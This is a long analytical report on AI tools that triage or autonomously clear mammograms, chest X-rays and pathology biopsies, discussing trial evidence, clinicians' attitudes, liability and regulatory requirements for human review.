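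| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its aim because the upper end of the confidence interval is just under the limit of 1.20. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes no difference and a modest increase.

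The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Here, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, says that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. This gives

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% with AI, and

5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0% without it, close to the reported 73.8%.

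Most of the gain therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. If some of these cancers would never have harmed the women, sensitivity could rise without much benefit. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The same paper reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves about 1.12, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reading. This approach can't save much more, because the number of readings can fall by at most half as long as a radiologist reads every mammogram once. Saving more than that would mean leaving some mammograms unread by radiologists.

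MASAI changed both the number of readers and the information they had, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes. The AI's marks may have helped one radiologist do as well as two. A low score could also have made some radiologists less careful, as in the experiments on automation bias. Overall, reading with AI did not miss noticeably more cancers than standard reading.

The results also don't imply that the single reader was unnecessary. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that, in past mammograms, 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10 from version 1.7 of the software, the version MASAI used. The other 12.9% scored 9 or below. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist would have read those mammograms, but no one would have read them if a tool had cleared every mammogram with those scores. A newer version gave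 a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers, leaving 6.5% below it. A clearing tool could use a lower cutoff, but it would then clear fewer mammograms.

### What breast radiologists wanted

While MASAI was recruiting women, Högberg, Larsson and Lång asked Swedish breast radiologists how they would prefer to use AI (*Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, 2023). Lång also worked on MASAI. Of the 105 members of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging, 47 answered, 38 of whom were positive or somewhat positive about AI-supported screening.

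| Preferred use of AI | Radiologists (out of 47) |
|---|---|
| Replacing one of the two readers | 21 (44.7%) |
| Adding to the two readers | 14 (29.8%) |
| Triage | 6 (12.8%) |
| Reading alone | 2 (4.3%) |
| None | 4 (8.5%) |

About three-quarters chose one of the first two options, both of which keep at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. The low figure for triage is harder to interpret, partly because the term has more than one meaning. In MASAI, it means deciding whether one or two readers examine a mammogram, but the British survey by de Vries and colleagues used it for mammograms that no human reads. The Swedish radiologists could also choose only one option, so those who preferred another may not have objected to triage.

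Workload seems to have influenced their attitudes. Radiologists who had more trouble finding time to read screening mammograms tended to be more positive about AI (a correlation of 0.37). But a tool can also add work. One radiologist found it annoying to keep going back to assess harmless findings the AI had marked, and said the interruptions made the work slower and more tiring. Others feared that radiologists would lose competence if they stopped seeing healthy mammograms regularly. This would be a bigger problem with clearing than with MASAI's arrangement, in which radiologists still see all the normal mammograms, though less often.

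When AI supported radiologists, 31 of the 47 considered the radiologist responsible to a high or somewhat high degree, compared with only 6 when AI read alone.

These radiologists answered in 2021, before MASAI had reported any results. The British readers answered even earlier, and 60% of them wanted independent prospective studies as a condition for adopting AI. They gave little weight to evidence from vendors. MASAI is a large prospective study of reducing the number of readers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that its size, randomisation and real-world setting make it stronger evidence than earlier technical studies. Repeating the Swedish survey now would show whether the trial has made radiologists more willing to accept triage, and whether that willingness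 extends to clearing.

### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced that it had received European certification for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms by itself. Vara calls this use "autonomous triage", although the tool clears these cases rather than just sorting them for radiologists. At least one radiologist will still read every other mammogram, according to Vara's press release. The certification covers organised screening programmes but not women with symptoms. MedTech Dive explains that the tool's regulatory class, IIb, indicates a medium to high risk. The Next Web notes that Vara has not named the body that assessed the tool.

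Vara's press release describes the German study PRAIM as an important part of the evidence. The study was published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The Next Web's summary of the results points out that PRAIM tested a different use of AI. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, where radiologists used AI to support the usual double reading. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it.

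The radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI, and they used it for 260,739 women, or about 56%. This makes the comparison of cancer rates less reliable, because the women screened with and without AI may have differed. But it also provides a rare record of what breast radiologists did when they had a choice. Because they still made the decision when they used AI, their use of it is weak evidence of how many would let it file a mammogram.

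Evidence for letting AI clear mammograms would have to include the number of cancers among those it filed. Neither Vara's announcement nor its press release gives this number or the share of mammograms the tool would clear. Suppose, for illustration, that human readers would find 6 cancers per 1,000 women, and that a tool clears half of all mammograms, including 2% of those with these cancers. About one in 4,200 cleared mammograms would then contain a cancer that a reader would have found. At 250,000 screenings a month, the volume Vara says its software handles, that would be about 30 cancers a month.

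The programme might still find more cancers overall if AI helped radiologists with the mammograms they did read. A health authority could reasonably prefer that outcome, but a radiologist might find it harder to accept because the women with those 30 cancers would have been better off under the old arrangement.

A Spanish trial of 31,301 women came closer to testing AI that clears cases on its own. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared standard double reading with a partly autonomous strategy in which radiologists did not read low-risk mammograms. The AI strategy found more cancers with less work. The Institut national du cancer describes the trial as "paired", meaning the researchers applied both strategies to the same women.

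The paired design is a safe way to count the cancers the AI would miss if it cleared mammograms on its own, because radiologists also read each one in the standard way. But it can't show how radiologists would feel about such clearing in practice, since none of them had to rely on the AI as the only reader.

| Study or product | Who reads a mammogram that the AI rates low-risk? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
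| MASAI | One radiologist | Randomised trial of 105,934 women |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | Study of 463,094 women in which radiologists chose whether to use AI |
| Spanish trial | No radiologist under the AI strategy, but two under the standard strategy | Paired trial of 31,301 women |
| Vara's certified tool | No radiologist, if the AI classes it as clearly normal | Vara cites PRAIM, which tested a different use |

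Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the tool immediately, because national guidelines must first permit it. The company says its software monitors each site and returns the site to full human reading if performance moves outside set limits. The certification means that a European body considered the tool acceptable to sell, but it is too early to know whether breast radiologists will agree to use it.

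### Chest X-rays

ChestLink, a chest X-ray AI made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, it checks each X-ray for 75 kinds of abnormality. If it finds none, it writes the report, and otherwise it sends the X-ray to a radiologist. Before a clinic starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs X-rays from that clinic through it. Slashdot's *EU Clears First Autonomous X-Ray-Analyzing AI* quotes a report in The Verge that most X-rays in primary care show no problems, so automatic reporting could save a lot of work there.

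Nash and colleagues cite studies in which AI tuned for autonomous reporting had sensitivity above 99% but specificity of only 28% to 67%. They give these figures for this type of AI and do not attribute them to ChestLink. Low specificity leaves radiologists with more normal X-rays to read. It also affects the safety of the cleared group, as shown by a hypothetical example with 1,000 X-rays and a sensitivity of exactly 99%.

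| Specificity | If 100 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal | If 500 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 253 cleared, 1 of them abnormal | 145 cleared, 5 of them abnormal (1 in 29) |
| 67% | 604 cleared, 1 of them abnormal | 340 cleared, 5 of them abnormal (1 in 68) |

A sensitivity of 99% could therefore mean one error in about 600 cleared X-rays or one in 29. A hospital that sees many sick patients would save less work and have a higher error rate among its cleared X-rays than a primary care service using the same tool.

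Many of these errors would be harmless, depending on what counts as abnormal. Nash and colleagues point out that "normal" has no standard definition for chest X-rays. One study they cite counted an X-ray as normal only if it had no abnormal findings, not even long-standing changes or variations in anatomy. The study also used a looser category, "unremarkable", for X-rays with minor findings. A tool that uses the looser category can clear more X-rays, but some of its reports will leave out findings that a radiologist might have mentioned.

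Even a correct result can mislead if the report doesn't take the patient's circumstances into account. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. The English pathologists had similar doubts about running AI on every case without the patient's history. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, the doctor who requested the X-ray could ask for a radiologist to review it. This would give some control to the person who knows the patient best, but that doctor would need a reason to doubt a normal report.

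AI reporting should also be compared with current care, in which patients may wait a long time for a report. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for one. They conclude that autonomous reporting could improve efficiency in the UK in the short term, but the law currently requires a human to sign each report.

Hospitals elsewhere in Europe can buy the technology. SIIM's *AI in Practice*, a webinar notice, says that the imaging company Sectra has acquired Oxipit and promotes AI that "safely clears normal chest exams from the worklist". This wording is promotional, and a product on the market may have few users. Only figures from hospitals would establish how many let ChestLink report X-rays without a radiologist, and whether any have tried this and stopped.

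### Accepting triage and accepting clearing

The breast surveys suggest that radiologists more readily accept AI that reduces the number of readers than AI that leaves mammograms unread. British readers preferred AI that replaces one of two readers to AI that clears normal mammograms. In Sweden, 21 radiologists preferred AI as one of two readers and 2 preferred it as the sole reader. But MASAI's arrangement differed somewhat from replacing one reader on every mammogram, and neither survey clearly included a choice between that arrangement and clearing normal mammograms.

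The difference is also greater in radiologists' behaviour than in their opinions. They have screened tens of thousands of women under MASAI's rules, which shows that they can work this way. It does not prove that they trusted the AI, because they were following a trial protocol. There is no comparable record of breast radiologists working with a tool that clears mammograms in routine screening.

People can also disagree about whether clearing gives up control. In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening*, a study of women's views, opinions varied most about triage that let AI alone read very low-risk mammograms. Supporters said humans could keep control without reading every mammogram, by sending complex, high-risk ones to experts and setting a flexible threshold, based on the AI's performance, so that AI alone read only very low-risk ones. A pathologist could make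 the same argument for working on the loop, and it would be strong if she helped to set the threshold. However, the participants were potential patients, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians find the argument convincing.

MASAI is less applicable to pathology than its results might suggest. European breast screening normally uses two readers, so the trial could remove one and still leave the other. Where only one pathologist reads a routine biopsy, AI can change the order of the cases, but it can't reduce the number of readers without clearing some cases itself. The other way to save time is to look at less of each slide, as cytotechnologists do with the 22 selected areas. Pathology comes closest to MASAI's arrangement where a department requires a second reading, such as for high-grade cervical biopsies, and AI could take over that reading. A pathologist might therefore welcome the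 Swedish results and still refuse, without contradiction, to let AI file biopsies.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how clinicians use a clearing tool after working with it for some time. Researchers could ask whether they left it switched on, how often they reopened cleared cases, and what they did after the first serious miss. Getting answers from new products such as Vara's will take years. Cervical laboratories have been able to leave slides unread since 1998, so it may be quickest to study their records and interview the people who decided whether to use the option.

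## Who answers for a case that no clinician has read?

When a pathologist signs a report, she answers for a diagnosis she made herself. When a tool clears a biopsy, the laboratory still has to issue a report, but no pathologist has looked at the slides. This is why the English pathologists whom King and colleagues interviewed expected to re-read cleared cases if their own names went on the reports.

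One pathologist interviewed compared signing a report on a case that no clinician had read to signing out a trainee's report without looking. The pathologist would never do that, even for a trainee about to become a consultant, because "you can't trust anyone that you're putting your name to".

A trainee who becomes a consultant starts to sign her own reports. She is no more accurate on her first day than she was the day before, but she now answers for her own mistakes. An AI tool can become more accurate, but it can't answer for its mistakes, so a person or an organisation has to.

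### What re-reading costs

The hypothetical laboratory has 1,000 biopsies, 300 of which contain cancer. Its tool clears 493 biopsies, including 3 with cancer. We assume a pathologist needs five minutes to read a biopsy.

| What pathologists do with the 493 cleared biopsies | Reading time for all 1,000 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them unread | 42 hours | 41 hours |
| Check each for two minutes | 59 hours | 25 hours |
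| Read each in full | 83 hours | None |

Reading every cleared biopsy in full uses up the time the tool was supposed to save, and the laboratory still has to pay for the tool. A quick check saves some of that time, but the pathologist would know that the AI had marked the slides negative. As in the Nottingham mammography experiment, seeing the AI's result could make her more likely to miss the cancers it missed. Her signature could therefore suggest a more careful reading than the patient received.

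Re-reading every cleared biopsy would find at most 3 more cancers, or one for every 14 hours of work. If only 10 of the 1,000 biopsies contained cancer, pathologists would have to re-read about 6,900 cleared biopsies to find one missed cancer, which would take nearly 580 hours. Patients would probably benefit more if pathologists spent that time on difficult cases.

The pathologist who signs may see it differently, because small risks add up. If she signed reports on 5,000 cleared biopsies a year, those reports would miss about 30 cancers a year in the first laboratory and about two every three years in the second. The department gains the time but she risks a complaint or a claim, so she has a reason to re-read even when the tool rarely makes mistakes, and making it more accurate may not stop her.

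### Clinician, hospital or manufacturer?

The laboratory could leave her name off the report, but someone would still have to answer for it. In England, existing law would probably determine who. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. According to *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce expects the ordinary law of contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) to govern most cases. Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, notes that the statement is guidance and does not bind the courts.

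If a pathologist reads a biopsy and misses a cancer, a court can ask whether a competent pathologist would have seen it. If a tool clears the biopsy and no pathologist reads it, the court would presumably have to ask whether it was reasonable to let the tool decide for that kind of tissue and at that setting. The person who made that choice may not be the pathologist whose name is on the report.

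Most of the English interviewees thought liability should stay with the pathologist, although some thought it would have to change before AI became part of normal practice. Keeping liability with the pathologist is simple for patients, who know whose judgment to question, and gives the pathologist a reason to be careful. It also suits manufacturers. Nash and colleagues report that the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the health professional responsible for every resulting decision. That is reasonable if the professional can reject the output, but Nash and colleagues find it hard to see how it could apply to autonomous AI.

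Even when a clinician reads the case, automation bias can make her signature a weaker guarantee than it seems. David Gibbs warns in The Pathologist that if workloads keep growing, pathologists may come to depend on AI because they have little alternative.

Refusing to use AI isn't always legally safe either. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. Pathologists face little risk of the second kind of liability while using AI to clear biopsies is far from normal practice, but that could change if many departments adopted it.

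The case for making the hospital liable is that it controls how the tool is used and benefits from the time saved. It chooses the product and decides which biopsies the tool may clear and at what score. The taskforce's final statement also discusses "non-delegable" duties of care, which an organisation still owes after giving the work to someone else. If a court held that a hospital owed its patients such a duty for their diagnoses, the hospital could not escape liability by blaming the company that supplied the AI.

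The manufacturer knows most about how the tool works and where it fails, and it can spread the cost of claims across all its customers. One charity told a UK government consultation that the manufacturer should be primarily liable when a defect in the product causes harm. But a missed cancer need not be a defect. If the manufacturer says that its tool finds 99% of cancers, and it does, then the 3 cancers among the 493 cleared biopsies are what the hospital was told to expect. The hospital was not obviously careless either if its own pathologists would have missed more.

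Those three patients would be diagnosed late and might have nobody to claim against. If a pathologist had read their biopsies and missed cancers that a competent colleague would have seen, the patients could have had a negligence claim. Clearing cases without a pathologist could therefore harm fewer patients but make it harder for those who are harmed to get compensation.

A manufacturer could close this gap by agreeing in advance to pay for missed cancers. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance for it. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system LumineticsCore, has said it accepts liability for the system's results. Its customers include primary care doctors who can't interpret retinal photographs and so could hardly accept liability for the results themselves.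 A company selling to pathologists has less reason to offer this, since its customers can read the slides.

The cost of such an offer would depend heavily on where hospitals used the tool. If each missed cancer led to an average payment of £50,000 (an invented figure), the manufacturer would need to charge about £300 per cleared biopsy in the laboratory with 300 cancers, but about £7 in the one with 10. Manufacturers would therefore find it much easier to accept liability in screening programmes, where the English interviewees were also most willing to let AI clear cases.

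### What clinicians say about liability

Surveys suggest doctors accept responsibility for decisions they make with AI. King and colleagues cite a survey in which most radiologists thought physicians should be liable when they use AI tools, although 41% thought the vendor should share at least some responsibility for FDA-certified products. They also cite research in which most physicians and patients thought the physician should be liable. Physicians were more likely than patients to think vendors and healthcare organisations should be liable.

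These questions were about doctors who use AI, so the answers may not apply to cases that no doctor reads. The Swedish breast radiologists were asked about both situations, and far fewer held the radiologist responsible when AI read alone.

Responses to a UK consultation show that liability for AI in healthcare is unsettled. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, invited evidence from December 2025 to February 2026 for a National Commission on how to regulate AI in healthcare, and received 761 responses. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), 50% of health professionals thought existing liability law was unfit for AI, and another 36% thought it worked in most cases but had gaps. People from industry were less worried, with 62% seeing gaps and 14% considering the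 law sufficient. Anyone could respond, so those who chose to may not represent their professions.

Respondents to the MHRA's consultation disagreed about whether the clinician, the healthcare provider or the manufacturer should be liable, and the MHRA did not count how many favoured each. It had suggested that they consider two scenarios, one where a professional wrongly overrides a correct AI result and one where a professional follows a wrong result. In both, a professional sees the result and makes a decision, so the consultation reveals little about what people think should happen when nobody reads the case.

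One health professional proposed that liability should depend on control, whether it was reasonable to rely on the AI, and how good the safeguards were. Under that principle, being on duty would not make a pathologist liable for a biopsy the AI had cleared, but she might share responsibility if she had helped set the tool's threshold. The hospital would be liable for using the tool on unsuitable tissue, and the manufacturer for a tool that performed worse than promised. The principle is fair to clinicians, but it doesn't settle who is liable for the misses that everyone expected.

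### Do the rules require a person to read every case?

Even if a hospital settled who is liable, it might still not be allowed to leave cases unread. Four rules often come up in this debate, and each covers something different.

| Rule | Does it cover tissue slides? | Must a clinician read every case? |
|---|---|---|
| UK radiation regulations, IR(ME)R | No | Yes, in effect |
| Article 22 of the UK's data protection law, the UK GDPR | Yes | No, but patients have rights over purely automated decisions |
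| FDA letter about a radiology AI tool | No | Yes, when using that tool |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Yes, for AI the Act classes as high-risk | No, but people must be able to oversee the AI |

The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, are the strictest of the four. Nash and colleagues read them as barring autonomous reporting, because each imaging study must have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator, and a human operator must sign the report. The regulations also treat a report as a clinical evaluation that covers what the findings mean for the patient, which depends on information the AI may not take into account.

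The Care Quality Commission, which enforces the regulations in England, takes the same view. Its guidance *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, dated January 2023 and still online in July 2026, states that only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the clinical evaluation, and that AI can support human decisions but can't legally replace them. The British Institute of Radiology likewise advises organisations to let only properly trained and authorised people perform clinical evaluations. A radiologist who signed a batch of reports without opening the images would meet the requirement for a human signature, but she could hardly claim to have evaluated the images.

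ChestLink's European certificate allows the company to sell the tool as a device, but this obstacle remains because IR(ME)R governs what a British hospital may do with it. Nash and colleagues want the regulations amended once professional bodies, regulators, patients and industry have agreed on how safe autonomous reporting must be.

But IR(ME)R applies only to ionising radiation, so it covers X-rays, CT scans and mammograms but not biopsies on glass slides. The clearest legal barrier to autonomous reporting in British radiology therefore doesn't exist in pathology. If pathologists re-read cleared biopsies, they will do so because of their own concerns about liability or their laboratories' policies, which would both be easier to change than national regulations.

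The UK GDPR applies to pathology too, because a biopsy report contains personal data. Nash and colleagues describe Article 22 as a right to opt out of decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. They count a clinical diagnosis as such a decision. A hospital could still use a clearing tool, but it would need to identify patients who had opted out and have enough staff to read their cases.

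The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with new provisions, under which a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The Act keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A pathologist who signed reports without opening the slides would probably not count as meaningfully involved, so these rules would still apply despite her signature.

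King and colleagues describe a letter in which the US FDA told healthcare providers that they still needed to interpret images that a particular radiology AI tool had not flagged, and ask whether this makes AI that screens out negative cases unrealistic. The letter shows only that hospitals can't use a triage tool to clear cases by ignoring the images it leaves unmarked. The FDA has been willing to let a tool work without a human reader when a company asks for this and provides the evidence, as with AutoPap and LumineticsCore.

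Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is. The article doesn't require anyone to check each medical diagnosis. It requires checks of individual results only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

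A clearing tool could therefore comply with Article 14, although the power to override a result is of little use if nobody sees it. A hospital would have a stronger case if the doctor who requested the test could ask for a human reading, as Nash and colleagues propose for chest X-rays. Article 14 does not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, a group that included medical devices in the original Act.

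### What the professional bodies want

British professional bodies want clinicians to keep overseeing AI, but they have not said that a clinician must always read every case. The Royal College of Pathologists' *House of Lords Science & Technology Committee consultation* (2026) calls oversight by pathologists critical "at this stage" because AI is still relatively unproven in healthcare. The College expects that AI may need a pathologist as a "human in the loop" in the short term. This wording leaves room for other arrangements later.

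The College also says pathologists would find it hard to answer for a tool's decisions now, because they see manufacturers' claims but struggle to get independent performance data. A review of 26 approved AI products for analysing pathology images found publicly available evidence of clinical validation for only half. A pathologist who agreed to let one of the others clear cases would have little evidence to defend that choice if a patient later sued.

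The Royal College of Pathologists (2026) told the MHRA that liability should be clearly allocated among manufacturers, providers and clinicians. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Expert clinicians must be at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, radiologists, medical physicists and radiographers jointly made a similar request. Neither proposal specifies whose name should go on a report that no clinician has checked.

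The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out what each must do to control risks, so that frontline staff don't carry "the full weight" of responsibility once a tool is in use. The Commission also wants patients to have redress if their care falls below what they could reasonably expect.

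Such contracts would help a hospital recover money from a manufacturer, but they might not reassure a pathologist, who may care more about a complaint to her professional regulator or about having failed a patient. The proposal on redress could also exclude expected misses, because when a tool that works as promised misses a patient's cancer, the patient may still have received care of a reasonable standard. These are only recommendations, and the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says that a government response will follow separately.

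### Would clearer liability raise trust?

Clearer liability would probably make pathologists more willing to leave cases unread, but it might not make them trust the tool more. In King and colleagues' revised theory of AI that screens out negative cases, guidance on liability is a condition for using the tool, but willingness to use it comes from confidence in its performance. Some interviewees thought that properly evaluating a tool would also reduce their worries about liability.

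Doctors in other specialties also worry about errors as well as being sued. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP engagement on AI regulation and the future of digital healthcare* reports that 54% of members surveyed in June 2025 raised concerns about liability, while 73% said the risk of error was their biggest concern about using AI in practice. A hospital that promised to cover every claim would remove the worry about liability but not the worry about error.

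For patients, accountability may be part of trust. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said that patients need clear accountability to trust that AI is safe. Patients can't evaluate a tool themselves, so knowing that someone will answer for it is one of the few assurances they have. Pathologists need this assurance less because they can look at validation studies and test the tool on their own cases.

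Pathologists could still learn something about a tool's accuracy from its manufacturer's promise to pay. A company that has agreed to compensate every patient whose cancer its tool misses will lose money if the tool misses many, so the promise suggests that the company believes its own figures. The promise is much weaker evidence if the contract has many exceptions or the company can pass the cost on to hospitals.

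Removing liability from clinicians without giving them better evidence is also dangerous. A pathologist who doubted a tool might stop objecting to it once she was no longer liable for its mistakes, although they would harm patients just as much. Her department would record greater acceptance, which managers could easily mistake for trust.

An experiment could distinguish pathologists' willingness to sign from their confidence in the tool. Researchers would describe the same tool to several groups of pathologists, changing only who was liable for its mistakes. They would ask each pathologist whether she would leave the cleared biopsies unread and how many cancers she expected the tool to miss. If more pathologists would leave the biopsies unread when the hospital or the manufacturer was liable, but they expected the tool to miss just as many cancers, then moving liability would have made them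 more willing to sign without making them more confident in the tool.

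## What would let clinicians supervise a tool instead of checking every case?

Even with clear rules on liability, pathologists would still have practical reasons for wanting to read every case. The pathologists and radiologists who raised these concerns have also suggested a remedy for each.

| Reason for wanting to read every case | Proposed remedy | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool may overlook the patient's history or a poor sample | Use it only for narrow, standardised tasks, and let clinicians ask for a human reading | English pathologists; Nash and colleagues |
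| Clinicians do not know its weaknesses | Test it in the department, and run it only on request at first | English pathologists |
| Clinicians may lose their sense of what is normal and be left with only hard cases | Mix some cleared cases back into their lists | Nash and colleagues |
| Nobody sees the errors in cleared cases | Have clinicians read a random sample | Nash and colleagues |

### Narrow tasks and a human reading on request

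The English pathologists were most willing to let AI clear cases in cervical screening, where the samples and possible results vary little. A study of treatment advice supports their caution about more complicated work. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, examined an AI system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. They used the records of 6,928 patients to estimate how well its recommendations would have worked, measured by a score that combines patients' outcomes at discharge with changes in how ill they were.

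Overall, the AI's choices scored 2.97 points higher than those of the original doctors. For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, they scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors' choices. That deficit could be due to chance, but the AI's performance relative to doctors was significantly worse for these patients than for the rest. The AI kept most of its advantage with the most severely ill patients, so these complex cases were not simply the sickest patients. A department that wants to confine a tool to easy cases has to find out which cases are hard for the tool, and an overall average doesn't show that.

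Even a tool with a narrow task can be given a poor sample, such as the partial lymph node that worried one interviewee. If the tool can answer only "normal" or "abnormal", it might well call that sample normal. In their earlier literature review, King and colleagues describe an argument that people will always have to judge whether a slide has enough tissue of good enough quality. A laboratory could let the tool clear a biopsy only after a member of staff has passed the slide as adequate. This check should take much less time than making a diagnosis.

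Missing context is harder to deal with. Under the proposal for chest X-rays, the doctor who requested the image could ask for a radiologist to review it. How well this works depends on whether doctors doubt the results of the patients whose disease was missed. Suppose doctors ask for a human reading of 50 of the 493 cleared biopsies in the hypothetical laboratory, which would take about four hours. If their doubts are unrelated to who has cancer, an average of 0.3 of the 3 missed cancers would be found. If they are suspicious about two of those three patients, both of those patients' cancers would be found.

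A smoker with a cough and weight loss stands out among people having a routine chest X-ray. Patients usually have a biopsy because something already looked suspicious, so general suspicion would single out fewer of them. A specific mismatch, such as a benign report on a lump that looked like cancer on the scan, would be more useful. The doctor can notice it only if the report makes clear that no pathologist has read the slides. Nash and colleagues want reports labelled as AI-generated for the sake of patients, and the label would help doctors too.

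### Getting to know a tool's weaknesses

The pathologists King and colleagues interviewed wanted each subspecialty in a department to test a tool, find its limits and write local guidance on using it. One said this had worked when the department moved to digital slides, because staff identified the kinds of error that occurred and set up a way to deal with each. The pathologists also wanted to know which data the developers had used to train and test the tool. They asked for trials that didn't exclude poor-quality slides, and for evidence that the tool made a difference to patients.

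Developers could supply some of this in writing. The review *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* recommends fact sheets that list a tool's intended uses, its performance in different patient groups, its known limitations and the criteria for stopping its use. A fact sheet can't describe how the tool will perform with a particular laboratory's stains and scanner, so the department still has to run its own test.

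Such a test needs hundreds of cases. The Antwerp laboratory tried its prostate tool on 20 past cases before using it as decision support, but a tool that made no mistakes on 20 cases could still have a true error rate as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit). To show with 95% confidence that a tool finds more than 99% of cancers, a department would need to test it on about 300 cancers and find that it missed none. A laboratory where 30% of biopsies contain cancer would see that many in 1,000 biopsies, but one where 1% do would need 30,000. The second laboratory could use cancers from its archive, provided it didn't leave out the badly prepared slides.

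Running the tool on request is a comfortable way to start, but it doesn't provide the evidence needed to let the tool clear cases without review. Pathologists expected to use AI for difficult cases, whereas a screening tool would mostly clear easy ones. After a year, they might know a lot about how it handles rare tumours but little about how often it calls a small cancer normal. The department could find out by running the tool on every case without showing pathologists its results, then checking what they had found in the cases it would have cleared.

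Clinicians who are familiar with a tool may still trust it too much or too little. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* cites a small study by Meyer in which pathologists were willing to trust AI regardless of its accuracy. Training may not correct this. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, radiologists assessed lung nodules on CT scans and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's. Varying the tutorial that introduced the tool had no significant effect on their assessments. But the radiologists changed their estimate of the chance of cancer in only 32 of 140 assessments and their follow-up advice in only 12, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

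A local test therefore helps most if the department decides in advance what result would stop it from using the tool. Otherwise, pathologists may get used to the AI and take their growing comfort as evidence that it works.

### Keeping a sense of normal

A screening tool changes the mix of cases clinicians see. In the laboratory with 300 cancers in 1,000 biopsies, pathologists would read 507 biopsies, 297 of them with cancer, so the share with cancer would rise from 30% to 59%. Where only 10 in 1,000 have cancer, the share would rise from 1% to about 3%.

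Nash and colleagues explain that regularly seeing normal images helps radiologists stay confident in calling an image normal. If they see mostly abnormal ones, their threshold for calling an image abnormal may shift. The concern is reasonable, but the paper presents it as a possibility and cites no measurements of it. The figures above suggest that any effect would be larger in a hospital clinic than in a screening programme. More normal cases would remain than those figures imply, because a tool tuned to miss very little raises many false alarms. Pathologists in the first laboratory would still see 210 benign biopsies, but these would be the ones the AI flagged as suspicious, not typical examples.

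Proposed remedies include keeping a mixed list or giving radiologists a random share of the normal images. If the first laboratory returned 100 of its 493 cleared biopsies to the reading list, the share with cancer would fall to 49%. At five minutes each, those 100 biopsies would take about 8 of the 41 hours saved. Getting the share back to 30% would mean reading all 493, so the remedy can only reduce the change.

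It does even less about hard cases, because adding easy biopsies to a list leaves just as many difficult ones on it. The generalists among the English pathologists feared this concentration of difficult work. If managers used the time saved to send pathologists more flagged biopsies, each would diagnose nearly twice as many cancers a day as before. Nash and colleagues also suggest more frequent breaks, which would help with fatigue but use up more of the time saved. A department could fairly offer its generalists part of that time, and would be wise to agree on this before introducing the tool.

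Trainees have the most to lose because they are still learning what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues note that recognising a normal image is sometimes considered harder than finding disease. They suggest giving trainees selected normal cases on teaching lists, or having them write a second report on images the AI has called normal. The second option would also provide a check on the AI, although a trainee is less likely than a consultant to catch a subtle miss.

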